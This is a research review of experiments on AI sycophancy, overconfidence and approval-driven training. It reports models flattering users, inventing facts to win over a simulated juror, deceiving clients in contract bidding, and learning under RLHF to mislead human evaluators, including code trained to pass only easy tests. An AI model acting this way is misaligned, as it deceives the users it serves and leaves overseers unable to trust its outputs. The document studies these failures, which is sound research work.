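The harm looks smaller when the sycophantic AI is compared with a neutral one. In an additional study of 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic AI didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral AI. Cheng and colleagues asked about slightly different things, including how right participants felt, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that part of the large gap in the earlier experiments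 came from the critical AI making people doubt themselves.

### Flattery, agreement and one-sided facts

Rathje and colleagues tried to separate the effects of agreement and compliments from an AI in three experiments on political issues such as gun control, each with more than 1,000 Americans. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that an AI instructed to validate people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while one instructed to question them did the reverse. Participants tended to see the validating AI as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased.

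In the third experiment, some AIs gave facts while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the shift in attitudes, while validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. If people enjoy the warmth but the selection of facts misleads them, an honest provider could offer a warm AI that still gives both sides, and perhaps lose little approval. A weak result in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues is consistent with this: a friendly tone raised people's trust in the integrity of a critical reply, but not of a supportive one.

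Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people talk with an AI that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either moved toward the user's position or kept its own. Moving toward the user raised trust when the tone was neutral and lowered it when the AI also paid compliments. People may take compliments as a sign that the agreement is insincere. If so, competition for approval could lead AIs to drop the compliments but keep agreeing with users, which is harder to notice.

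Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected about 144,000 Reddit posts and comments from the second half of 2025 for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. Many users complained about the same warning sign, opening lines that praised their question. Some tested the chatbot by proposing a bad business idea, or gave the same prompt to a rival and got criticism where ChatGPT had given praise. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought out the affirmation. The researchers found this material by searching for words related to sycophancy, so it can't be used to estimate what share of users notice it. But it suggests that some people who notice agreement choose it anyway, and such people raise the threshold in the simple contest model.

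### Advice on thirty decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks that economists often study, and got results that few of their colleagues expected. The tasks included splitting money with a stranger, investing, estimating a tax bill and rating a policy. Some had a right answer, and others depended on the person's preferences.

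1. Participants read the task and said which way they were leaning, for example toward giving the stranger a lot or a little.
2. For each task, a random draw decided whether they would get no chat, a chat with a baseline AI, or a chat with a more sycophantic AI. The baseline AI had instructions to be friendly and brief. The other AI had the same instructions plus one to help people feel confident in their leaning.
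3. After the chat, which lasted up to four minutes, they made their final choice. Most of the tasks involved real money.

The baseline AI was already sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, it moved people away from that leaning. Without a chat, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. With the baseline AI, the gap was 0.22 smaller, or about a fifth. On tasks with a right answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations.

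A likely explanation is that someone who leans one way has already thought of the reasons for it, so the considerations that point the other way may be the new ones, even if they are only 38% of the total. Conlon and Schwardmann argue against some other explanations. If the AI had only given people more time to think, the content of the chats wouldn't have mattered, but the gap shrank less where the AI raised a larger share of supporting considerations. Accuracy also improved, which wouldn't have happened if the AI had just made choices more random.

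The two economists also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the effect of a sycophantic AI on these tasks. Of these, 82% expected it to push people further apart. Only six predicted both that the AI would bring choices closer together and that sycophancy itself would work against this.

In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning. The extra agreement canceled most of the movement that the baseline advice had caused, leaving the gap between the two groups about the same as with no chat. The more sycophantic AI also reduced errors by less than the baseline did, though that difference wasn't always statistically significant, and it increased people's certainty by more.

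Participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic AI. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, from an average of about 65%, although the evidence for this difference is weak. These effects are tiny, and the choice of underlying model mattered more. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 points higher than GPT-4o on usefulness, and people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to ask for it again. The two models differ in many ways, so the experiment doesn't show what people liked about the newer one. Still, on these tasks a developer would have gained more approval by offering the newer model than by changing how much the AI agreed with users.

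### The level of agreement people prefer

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may like a certain amount of agreement and dislike more than that, and that existing models may already be close to the preferred amount. A simple version of the idea is

approval = best possible approval − k(s − s*)²

where s is the share of considerations that support the user, s* is the share the user likes best, and k is how quickly approval falls on either side. Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers have a similar preferred point.

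If approval follows this curve, the experiment gives an upper limit for s*. People liked 62% slightly better than 77%, so the peak must be below the midpoint of about 70%. The experiment gives no lower limit because nobody talked to an AI that agreed less than the baseline. People might prefer 62%, 50%, or an AI that mostly argued against them. For personal dilemmas, the choices in Ibrahim and colleagues' study suggest that the peak is above neutral for many people. But 45.4% of participants picked the neutral or challenging AI, so probably no single peak suits everyone.

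If users prefer a certain level of sycophancy, that preference would limit how sycophantic AIs become, but if the level is above neutral, it would also push honest providers toward it. An AI that gave balanced accounts would gain approval by leaning slightly toward the user's view, and it could do this without saying anything false, by leaving out some of the reasons against that view. Personalization would let a provider find the level each user prefers, including for users who prefer a very high one.

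To see whether developers are making their models agree with users more, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline AI in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the enhanced version. The earliest few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the upward trend since 2024 has been slight and not statistically significant. At that rate, models would take about ten years to reach the level of the enhanced version.

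We would expect this result if developers had reached the preferred level of sycophancy and stopped, but also if they were deliberately holding sycophancy down, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update in 2025. The scan covers only first replies to the 30 decision tasks, written under the experiment's instructions to be friendly and brief. A model could have become more flattering about people's quarrels, or during long conversations, without affecting the result. The scan also doesn't include models released since the study appeared in May 2026.

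### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Subject | Versions of the AI | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Quarrels, imagined and real | Defends the user, or blames the user | Higher for the defender |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal dilemmas | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |
| Rathje and colleagues | Political issues | Validating or questioning, among others | The validating one seemed less biased |
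| Sun and Wang | Self-driving cars | Moves toward the user or not, with or without compliments | Agreement raised trust only without compliments |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decision tasks | Mildly sycophantic, or more so | Slightly lower for the more sycophantic one |

The experiments seem to conflict largely because they compared different things. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people like support better than blame, and Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people who already have a supportive AI want more support. Someone can easily prefer support to blame without wanting more support than they already get. The findings on judgment also conflict less than they seem to. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues had no effect on attitudes, while versions with special instructions sometimes did. Ordinary models did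 not push people further in the direction they already leaned in either study.

The subject probably matters too. An argument with a sister involves a person's view of themselves as decent, and few people care as much about their estimate of someone's tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, which is weak evidence against this explanation. But their moral tasks involved decisions such as how to divide prize money between two strangers, and they concede that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or ego is at stake. Their participants also asked for AI help less often on moral tasks than on others, and more often on tasks with a right answer. If people behave this way outside the laboratory, they will tend to consult AI on questions where its mistakes are easiest to discover, although many still ask it about their relationships.

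Another difference is that Cheng and colleagues only asked people how likely they were to return, while Conlon and Schwardmann carried out the stated choice for a random 1% of participants. Real consequences should make people answer more carefully, but this probably explains little here, since the usefulness and enjoyment ratings had no consequences and were also lower for the more sycophantic AI.

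None of these figures can be used as an estimate of p, the chance that someone who misses a falsehood picks the pleasing answer, because no participant in the newer experiments chose between a true and a false answer to the same question. Roughly, p appears to be well above one half when the other answer blames the user, and close to one half when both answers are supportive. In the second case, the true answer would win even if only a few users spotted the error.

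### From one conversation to a choice of provider

Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, because users prefer sycophantic AI. Conlon and Schwardmann find little sign that market forces will make it worse. Both groups use what people said a few minutes after a chat to predict what they will do over months of using and paying for a product.

These experiments last a single session, so people rate the advice before they have lived with its results. Someone who takes an AI's advice not to apologize may lose a friend, and may or may not blame the AI. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the chance that the truth will come out later keeps a source honest, but these experiments end before it can come out. Longer experiments might not help much with quarrels, because a person who never apologizes doesn't find out what an apology would have achieved.

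In the longest experiment, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had up to 12 conversations with it, mostly about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People in the sycophantic group consistently found the conversations more helpful than the other groups did and felt better after them. They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the AI remembered nothing between sessions. But they reported being less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group did, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. So the appeal of agreement doesn't wear off within 12 conversations, and a small harm can build up without putting people off.

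However, participants in this study could not switch to another AI. They could only drop out, and they did so at similar rates in all three AI groups, about 16% overall. If a flattering AI were much better at keeping users, fewer people should have dropped out of its group, but participants received a bonus for finishing, which would have hidden a modest difference.

Experience may make people somewhat harder to mislead. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning after talking to the baseline AI than less frequent users did. They may have learned to discount the AI's agreement with them, or they may have already differed from less frequent users in other ways. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to let people switch freely between providers for months, on questions whose answers eventually become known,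 and see which providers they stay with after bad advice.

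## Experiments on whether people reward confidence over accuracy

On many factual questions, users have no view for an AI to agree with, but a confident tone may still win their approval. Researchers have measured how well a confident tone hides mistakes (which lowers d in the contest model) more thoroughly than how much it pleases people (which raises p).

### What users learn from an explanation

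In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people each read an AI's answers to 40 questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Some people got exam-style multiple choice questions, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others got trivia, answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' certainty, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time.

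A language model's internal probabilities measure its confidence, but users normally don't see them. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. The estimates of people who had read the models' ordinary explanations were higher for the right one about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about their errors that was missing from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the AI too much.

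In a second experiment, the researchers kept the answers the same and changed the explanations. The explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and ranged from a single sentence to about 100 words. Each increase in stated confidence or in length made people think the answer was more likely to be right, but the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Kim and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

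Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's estimates were better in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across these experiments, they went along with the AI 82% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little without a better one, and when people overrode the AI they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions.

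### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected separate judgments of whether people believed an answer and whether they approved of it. They had five language models write how-to guides, news summaries and product descriptions, with hidden instructions to be cautious or assertive, or with no instruction about style. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves.

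| Tone | Share with factual errors, according to the researchers | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% | 57% |
| No instruction | 20.3% | 4.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% | 9% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in them, despite being instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

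The last column is a rough estimate of d, and only the cautious tone exceeds the contest model's threshold of 0.29 for p = 0.7. The exact values are not very reliable, because the researchers checked only about 60 answers per tone and the crowdworkers' figures are majority verdicts, so individual raters may have spotted more. But the large differences between tones suggest that an assertive false answer is much harder to catch than a cautious one.

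Answers that seemed more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run either way, since a good answer may seem assertive because it is good. The instruction to be assertive raised quality scores only slightly, while the cautious answers scored worst. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so raters may have disliked their lack of content as much as their tone.

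The models also refused more requests when told to be cautious (24% instead of 3.5%). The table excludes refusals. In a related analysis, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. Training on such scores would penalize a model less for inventing an answer than for declining to give one.

### Plain statements and hedges

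Raters don't seem to reward an AI for saying it is certain. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four collections of preference data for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and for hedges, such as "maybe". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, plain text did a little better than text with either kind of expression, and hedged text did worst. These differences are small, and some of the dislike of hedges may be justified, because hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

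A plain statement may win users' approval because people already take it as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, along with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked them to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up later. About 90% relied on the answer, whether the reply opened with an expression of certainty or with plain words such as "The answer is". After a hedge, about 90% chose to look it up. An AI can therefore gain users' trust just by leaving out its doubts, which is harder to notice in a transcript than an explicit claim of certainty.

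*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on AI search answers. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people's own answers more accurate but also made people less confident in the AI's answer and less willing to act on it. A provider whose AI admitted uncertainty would serve its users better but might still get lower ratings.

General warnings may be a worse tradeoff. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health questions, warnings about risk lowered people's trust in language models on every scale but did not change how confident they were in their decisions about whether to rely on the AI.

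Some displays of uncertainty increase acceptance of AI answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty roughly word by word made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without helping them detect its errors. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. If providers choose between these displays by how users react, they may well pick the word-by-word version, which looks candid and increases agreement.

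### What reward models learn about confidence

A reward model can turn raters' mild dislike of hedges into a strong one. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model trained on the same preference data. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, but they had chosen hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough because the reward model scored fragments that contained no answer, but a model trained to maximize those scores would almost never hedge.

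Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found the same bias with numerical confidence scores. They attached either a high score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to identical answers. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence versions, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer.

Leng and colleagues also write that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell in most of the tests for one of their two models, Llama 3 8B. When this model worked through grade-school math problems step by step, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Error and accuracy add up to almost exactly 1 both times, which suggests that the model claimed near certainty before and after training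 and was better calibrated only because it got more answers right.

The bias persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led a public ranking at the time. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers but not others. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the one without the hedge higher. When the correct answer had the hedge and the wrong one didn't, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

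Length used to be a similar weakness. The oldest of the five models favored long correct answers, but several newer ones favored short answers, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a correct one stretched to nearly 500 words. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length and went too far. So developers can change a bias they know about, but they may overcorrect.

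Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias against hedging without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that distinguishes hedged from plain answers, and removed it. The model then still scored the plain answer higher on questions it had ranked correctly, but scored the hedged answer higher on questions it had gotten wrong. Average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The reward models evidently had some information about when a hedge was appropriate, which the blanket penalty had obscured.

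Leng and colleagues tried a different remedy, rewarding high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. This lowered calibration error in most of their tests and barely changed scores on two chat benchmarks. But the method uses no answer key, so it ties confidence to approval and teaches the model to be confident in wrong answers that raters preferred.

Other researchers blame preference training more broadly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 position paper, says that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before instruction tuning and RLHF, which damage their calibration even when accuracy improves. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that direct preference optimization, a method that trains on raters' choices without a separate reward model, pushes a model's probabilities toward extremes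 that don't reflect how often it is right. This happens because the method rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Approval can't be the whole explanation for overconfidence, however, because models also become overconfident when no rater is involved. An overconfident chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its users like confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether the answer is correct raised models' confidence on mathematical problems and made their overconfidence worse. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that as a widely used training algorithm of this type made models more accurate, their confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

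### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of hallucination to how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer containing a falsehood.

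Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that admits when it doesn't know scores 60, and the model that always guesses scores 64 on average. If developers keep the model with the higher score, they will usually keep the one that guesses, which gives an average of 36 wrong answers where the other would admit ignorance.

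This is competition for test scores, not user approval. Scores depend on an answer key, so agreeing with the grader or sounding sure doesn't raise them. But both kinds of competition can encourage models to answer when unsure, and someone who sees only the finished model can't tell which one caused the habit.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. Each question would state a confidence threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is c, the expected score from answering is

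c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, and adding ct to both sides gives c > t, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right would gain an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. At 60%, the average would be 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should say "I don't know". In the 100-question example, the model that always guesses would average 64 − 36 × 3 = −44 points, and the other would still score 60.

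Stating the threshold in the question lets one model do well at every level of caution, because it can answer only when its confidence is high enough. But the rule doesn't reward hedging above the threshold, so a model that is 80% sure gets the same score whether it writes "probably" or "certainly".

### When users discover the errors

Users can impose a similar penalty if they find out which answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a 50-round game about capital cities. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking the answer up, which matches the rule above with t = 0.5. They learned their result after each round. Three groups of 25 people played with different versions of the AI.

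When the AI sounded sure only about right answers and hedged only on wrong ones, people made the best choice 97% of the time, which shows they can use reliable hedges. In the second version, the AI sounded sure about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. People made the best choice 76% of the time in those rounds, and only 86% in the remaining 30, when the AI's wording was reliable again. In the third version, the AI instead hedged on five right answers early on. People made the best choice 66% of the time at first but recovered to 98%, so overconfidence did more lasting damage than excessive caution.

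*Learning to Trust* (2026) estimates how quickly people adjust their trust in an AI as they learn whether it was right. The learning rate measures how much one result changes their trust. When the AI was overconfident, the rate was 0.46 after it was wrong and 0.29 after it was right. When the AI was underconfident, the rate was 0.14 after it was wrong and 0.51 after it was right. With feedback, an AI can therefore lose trust by overclaiming and gain it by being right more often than its confidence suggested.

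But feedback doesn't always protect people who are unsure. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked with an AI that tried to persuade them, and some learned that it had argued for a false answer four times in a row. It still persuaded those who had been unsure of their own answer 61% of the time, compared with 21% for those who had been very confident.

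Feedback is also rarer outside the laboratory, and the penalty for guessing shrinks quickly when errors go unnoticed. Suppose a provider gains one unit of goodwill for every answer that seems right and loses three for every error the user catches. If users catch every error, guessing raises expected goodwill only when the chance of being right is above 75%. If they catch half, a wrong answer loses one unit on average and the threshold drops to 50%. If they catch a quarter, a wrong answer has no net effect on average, so any guess with a chance of being right raises expected goodwill.

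Hedges also need to mark the answers that are likely to be wrong, and current models often misplace them. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A user who ignored every hedged answer would lose some correct ones, and 40.2% of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares hedges that researchers placed only on an AI's mistakes with hedges placed according to the AI's own uncertainty. With the first kind, people accepted 34% of the mistakes instead of 59%. With the second, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct turns. Acceptance fell by about 16 percentage points on flagged mistakes and by 18 on correct turns, though neither drop was statistically significant. If that pattern holds, a provider whose model hedges this imprecisely would lose about as much approval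 for its correct answers as for its wrong ones.

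## Experiments that train models to win an audience

People's preferences for agreement and confidence are often mild, but training can turn a mild preference into something a model does almost every time.

### How training magnifies a small preference

In the last step of RLHF, the developer looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β is the penalty for each unit of drift. A smaller β gives the reward more weight relative to staying close to the starting model.

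As in the many-round model by Ferbach and colleagues, the best possible solution reweights each answer by an exponential of its reward, here exp(reward / β). For any two answers A and B, this means

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(A's reward advantage / β)

Shapira and colleagues build their analysis on the same formula, although their β is the inverse of this one.

Suppose raters only slightly prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, picking it 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the flattering answer then has a reward advantage of 0.2. If a model starts out giving the two answers equally often, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of flattery by about 1.2, and the model flatters 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4, and the model flatters 88% of the time. With β = 0.05, it flatters 98% of the time.

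The increase also depends on how the model behaved before training. If it had flattered only 1% of the time, training with β = 0.1 would raise this to about 7%. Shapira and colleagues note that the amplification nearly disappears when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. Training should therefore increase flattery less on questions where a model's knowledge is firm than on those where it is uncertain.

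A developer who sees sycophancy fall after gentle training could even see it rise after harder training. This can happen if every correcting answer earns a reward of 0.1, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers earn nothing and the other earns 1, perhaps because the reward model overrates some flattering phrase. Corrections score higher on average, and training with β = 1 makes agreement slightly rarer. Harder training, with β = 0.1, multiplies the odds of agreement by about 81, almost entirely because of the one overrated answer.

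Researchers call it over-optimization when further training raises the measured reward but makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the classic demonstration in 2023. They used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimized answers for an imitation's score, that score kept rising, while the original model's score rose at first and then fell. The experiment defined answer quality as the original model's score, so the imitation's errors were enough to cause the decline, even without human raters who might prefer flattery.

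### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training models to please an audience also makes them deceptive. The title is their term for competitive success that brings worse behavior. They trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on three tasks.

1. The model reads a real text, which is an Amazon listing for an electronic product, the biography of a political candidate, or a news article. It writes two sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts based on that text.
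2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini but with different personas, comment on the two messages and choose one.
3. The model trains on the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning it wrote before that message.

A second training method, text feedback, also teaches the model to predict the audience's comments. Each task used 1,024 texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models were instructed to stay truthful.

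Training made the messages modestly more popular. The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content.

| Share of messages with | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, choices only | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, choices only | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
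| Populism (elections) | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The paper's summary reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. This is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The summary omits that Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, from 7.78% to 5.53%, or from about 80 posts to 57, even though its posts also became more popular. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales from the Llama model trained on choices only with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from the Llama model trained with text feedback.

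Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. If we treat the messages as independent, the two changes in social media disinformation are about the only ones that chance wouldn't easily explain, and they go in opposite directions. Still, nine of the ten combinations of model and measure showed an increase, which is some evidence of a real effect.

The automated labels add more uncertainty. El and Zou compared them with human labels on 20 messages per measure. They agreed on 18 of the 20 for four of the measures, and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. That level of agreement would be good enough for measuring a common fault but not a rare one. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one in a hundred honest sales pitches, the false alarms would outnumber all the cases it found in untrained Qwen's pitches. Some of the flagged faults are also minor. One post said that a bombing had killed 80 people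 when the article said at least 78, and one pitch called a watch case silicone when the listing didn't mention silicone.

When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographics such as age and income instead of personal biographies, the models gained at least as much popularity on average. Populism rose again, by an average of 19%, and misrepresentation rose by 18%. But election disinformation didn't rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The rise in populism is therefore the most consistent effect, but a populist statement can be true.

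The researchers also asked people to choose between pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation, so the simulated audience predicted human approval well, at least for sales. This result doesn't show that people were choosing the false pitches. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches contained misrepresentation, so even if all of those had won instead of half, the overall win rate would have risen by 1.3 percentage points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing or exaggeration too vague for GPT-4o to flag.

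### Rivalry or optimization?

There is little rivalry in El and Zou's training, although they describe their result as an effect of competition. The same model writes both messages, neither message can include criticism of the other, and the audience never sees the original text. In some of the economic models rivals expose falsehoods, but nobody in this training can do so.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect without a rival. They turned 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey court into a game. A small Qwen model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented facts easy to identify. The reward is almost entirely the increase in the juror's stated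 probability of guilt, and it does not depend on whether the defendant was guilty.

The untrained 4-billion-parameter model raised a juror's probability from 10% by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, the average increase was 86 points, which left the juror nearly certain, and the number of facts the model invented rose from about one per game to more than six. Training against a more open-minded juror, who started at 50%, led to invented facts in 73% of games instead of nearly all of them. The models also invented facts in two tasks they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

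Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 of these games to see which tactics were associated with the largest changes in the juror's belief. Misrepresenting the evidence, pressuring the juror and inventing facts were among the most successful, but so were logical argument and anchoring. The reward did not favor honest tactics over dishonest ones.

The models may not have invented all of these claims deliberately. When the researchers asked them whether their invented claims were true, the models got worse at recognizing the false ones as training went on. A model that doesn't recognize that its claim is false is inaccurate but not clearly dishonest.

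This kind of training doesn't always increase deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning toward business goals raised the rate of deception by only 2 percentage points, which was not statistically clear. Wei and colleagues used twice as many steps, but their tasks and models also differed, so we can't tell whether more training would have changed the result.

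*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has two AIs bid against each other for a contract. Each bidder has a private profile listing its true abilities and costs, and GPT-4o plays a client who sees only what the bidders say. The researchers tested six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 50 scenarios. With no instructions about deception, the models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of single-round sessions. When bidders had several rounds and could challenge each other's claims, the figure was still 80 to 92%, perhaps because the client had no way to find out who was right.

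Each model then reviewed one session and rewrote its own strategy. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%. Both rates also rose for the other five models. The models were already deceiving the client in most sessions, so this doesn't show that competition made them start deceiving. The revision also changed only their written instructions, not the models themselves.

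When the models were steered toward honesty during the revision, Gemini won every contract and deceived the client in a smaller share of its turns, but it made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four when it revised its strategy freely. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as extra rhetorical effort, but they define it as a count of deceptive claims.

Training can therefore increase falsehood even without rivalry. In some simulations, it is enough to reward a model for convincing a judge who can't check what it says. The experiments on debate address whether adding an opponent who can expose errors would reverse this.

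### Human evaluators

Simulated judges may be easier to fool than people. In a large study of real people's political attitudes, published in Science in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and prompting methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is more worrying than a result from simulated voters, because the persuasion worked on people.

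In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people more for correctly judging whether a model's output was right. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it.

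The researchers trained the story model once with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and once with a reward model based on earlier judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people typically write only two or three simple tests.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that evaluators did not accept, before training | The same, after training |
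|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Stories, earlier judgments | 6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

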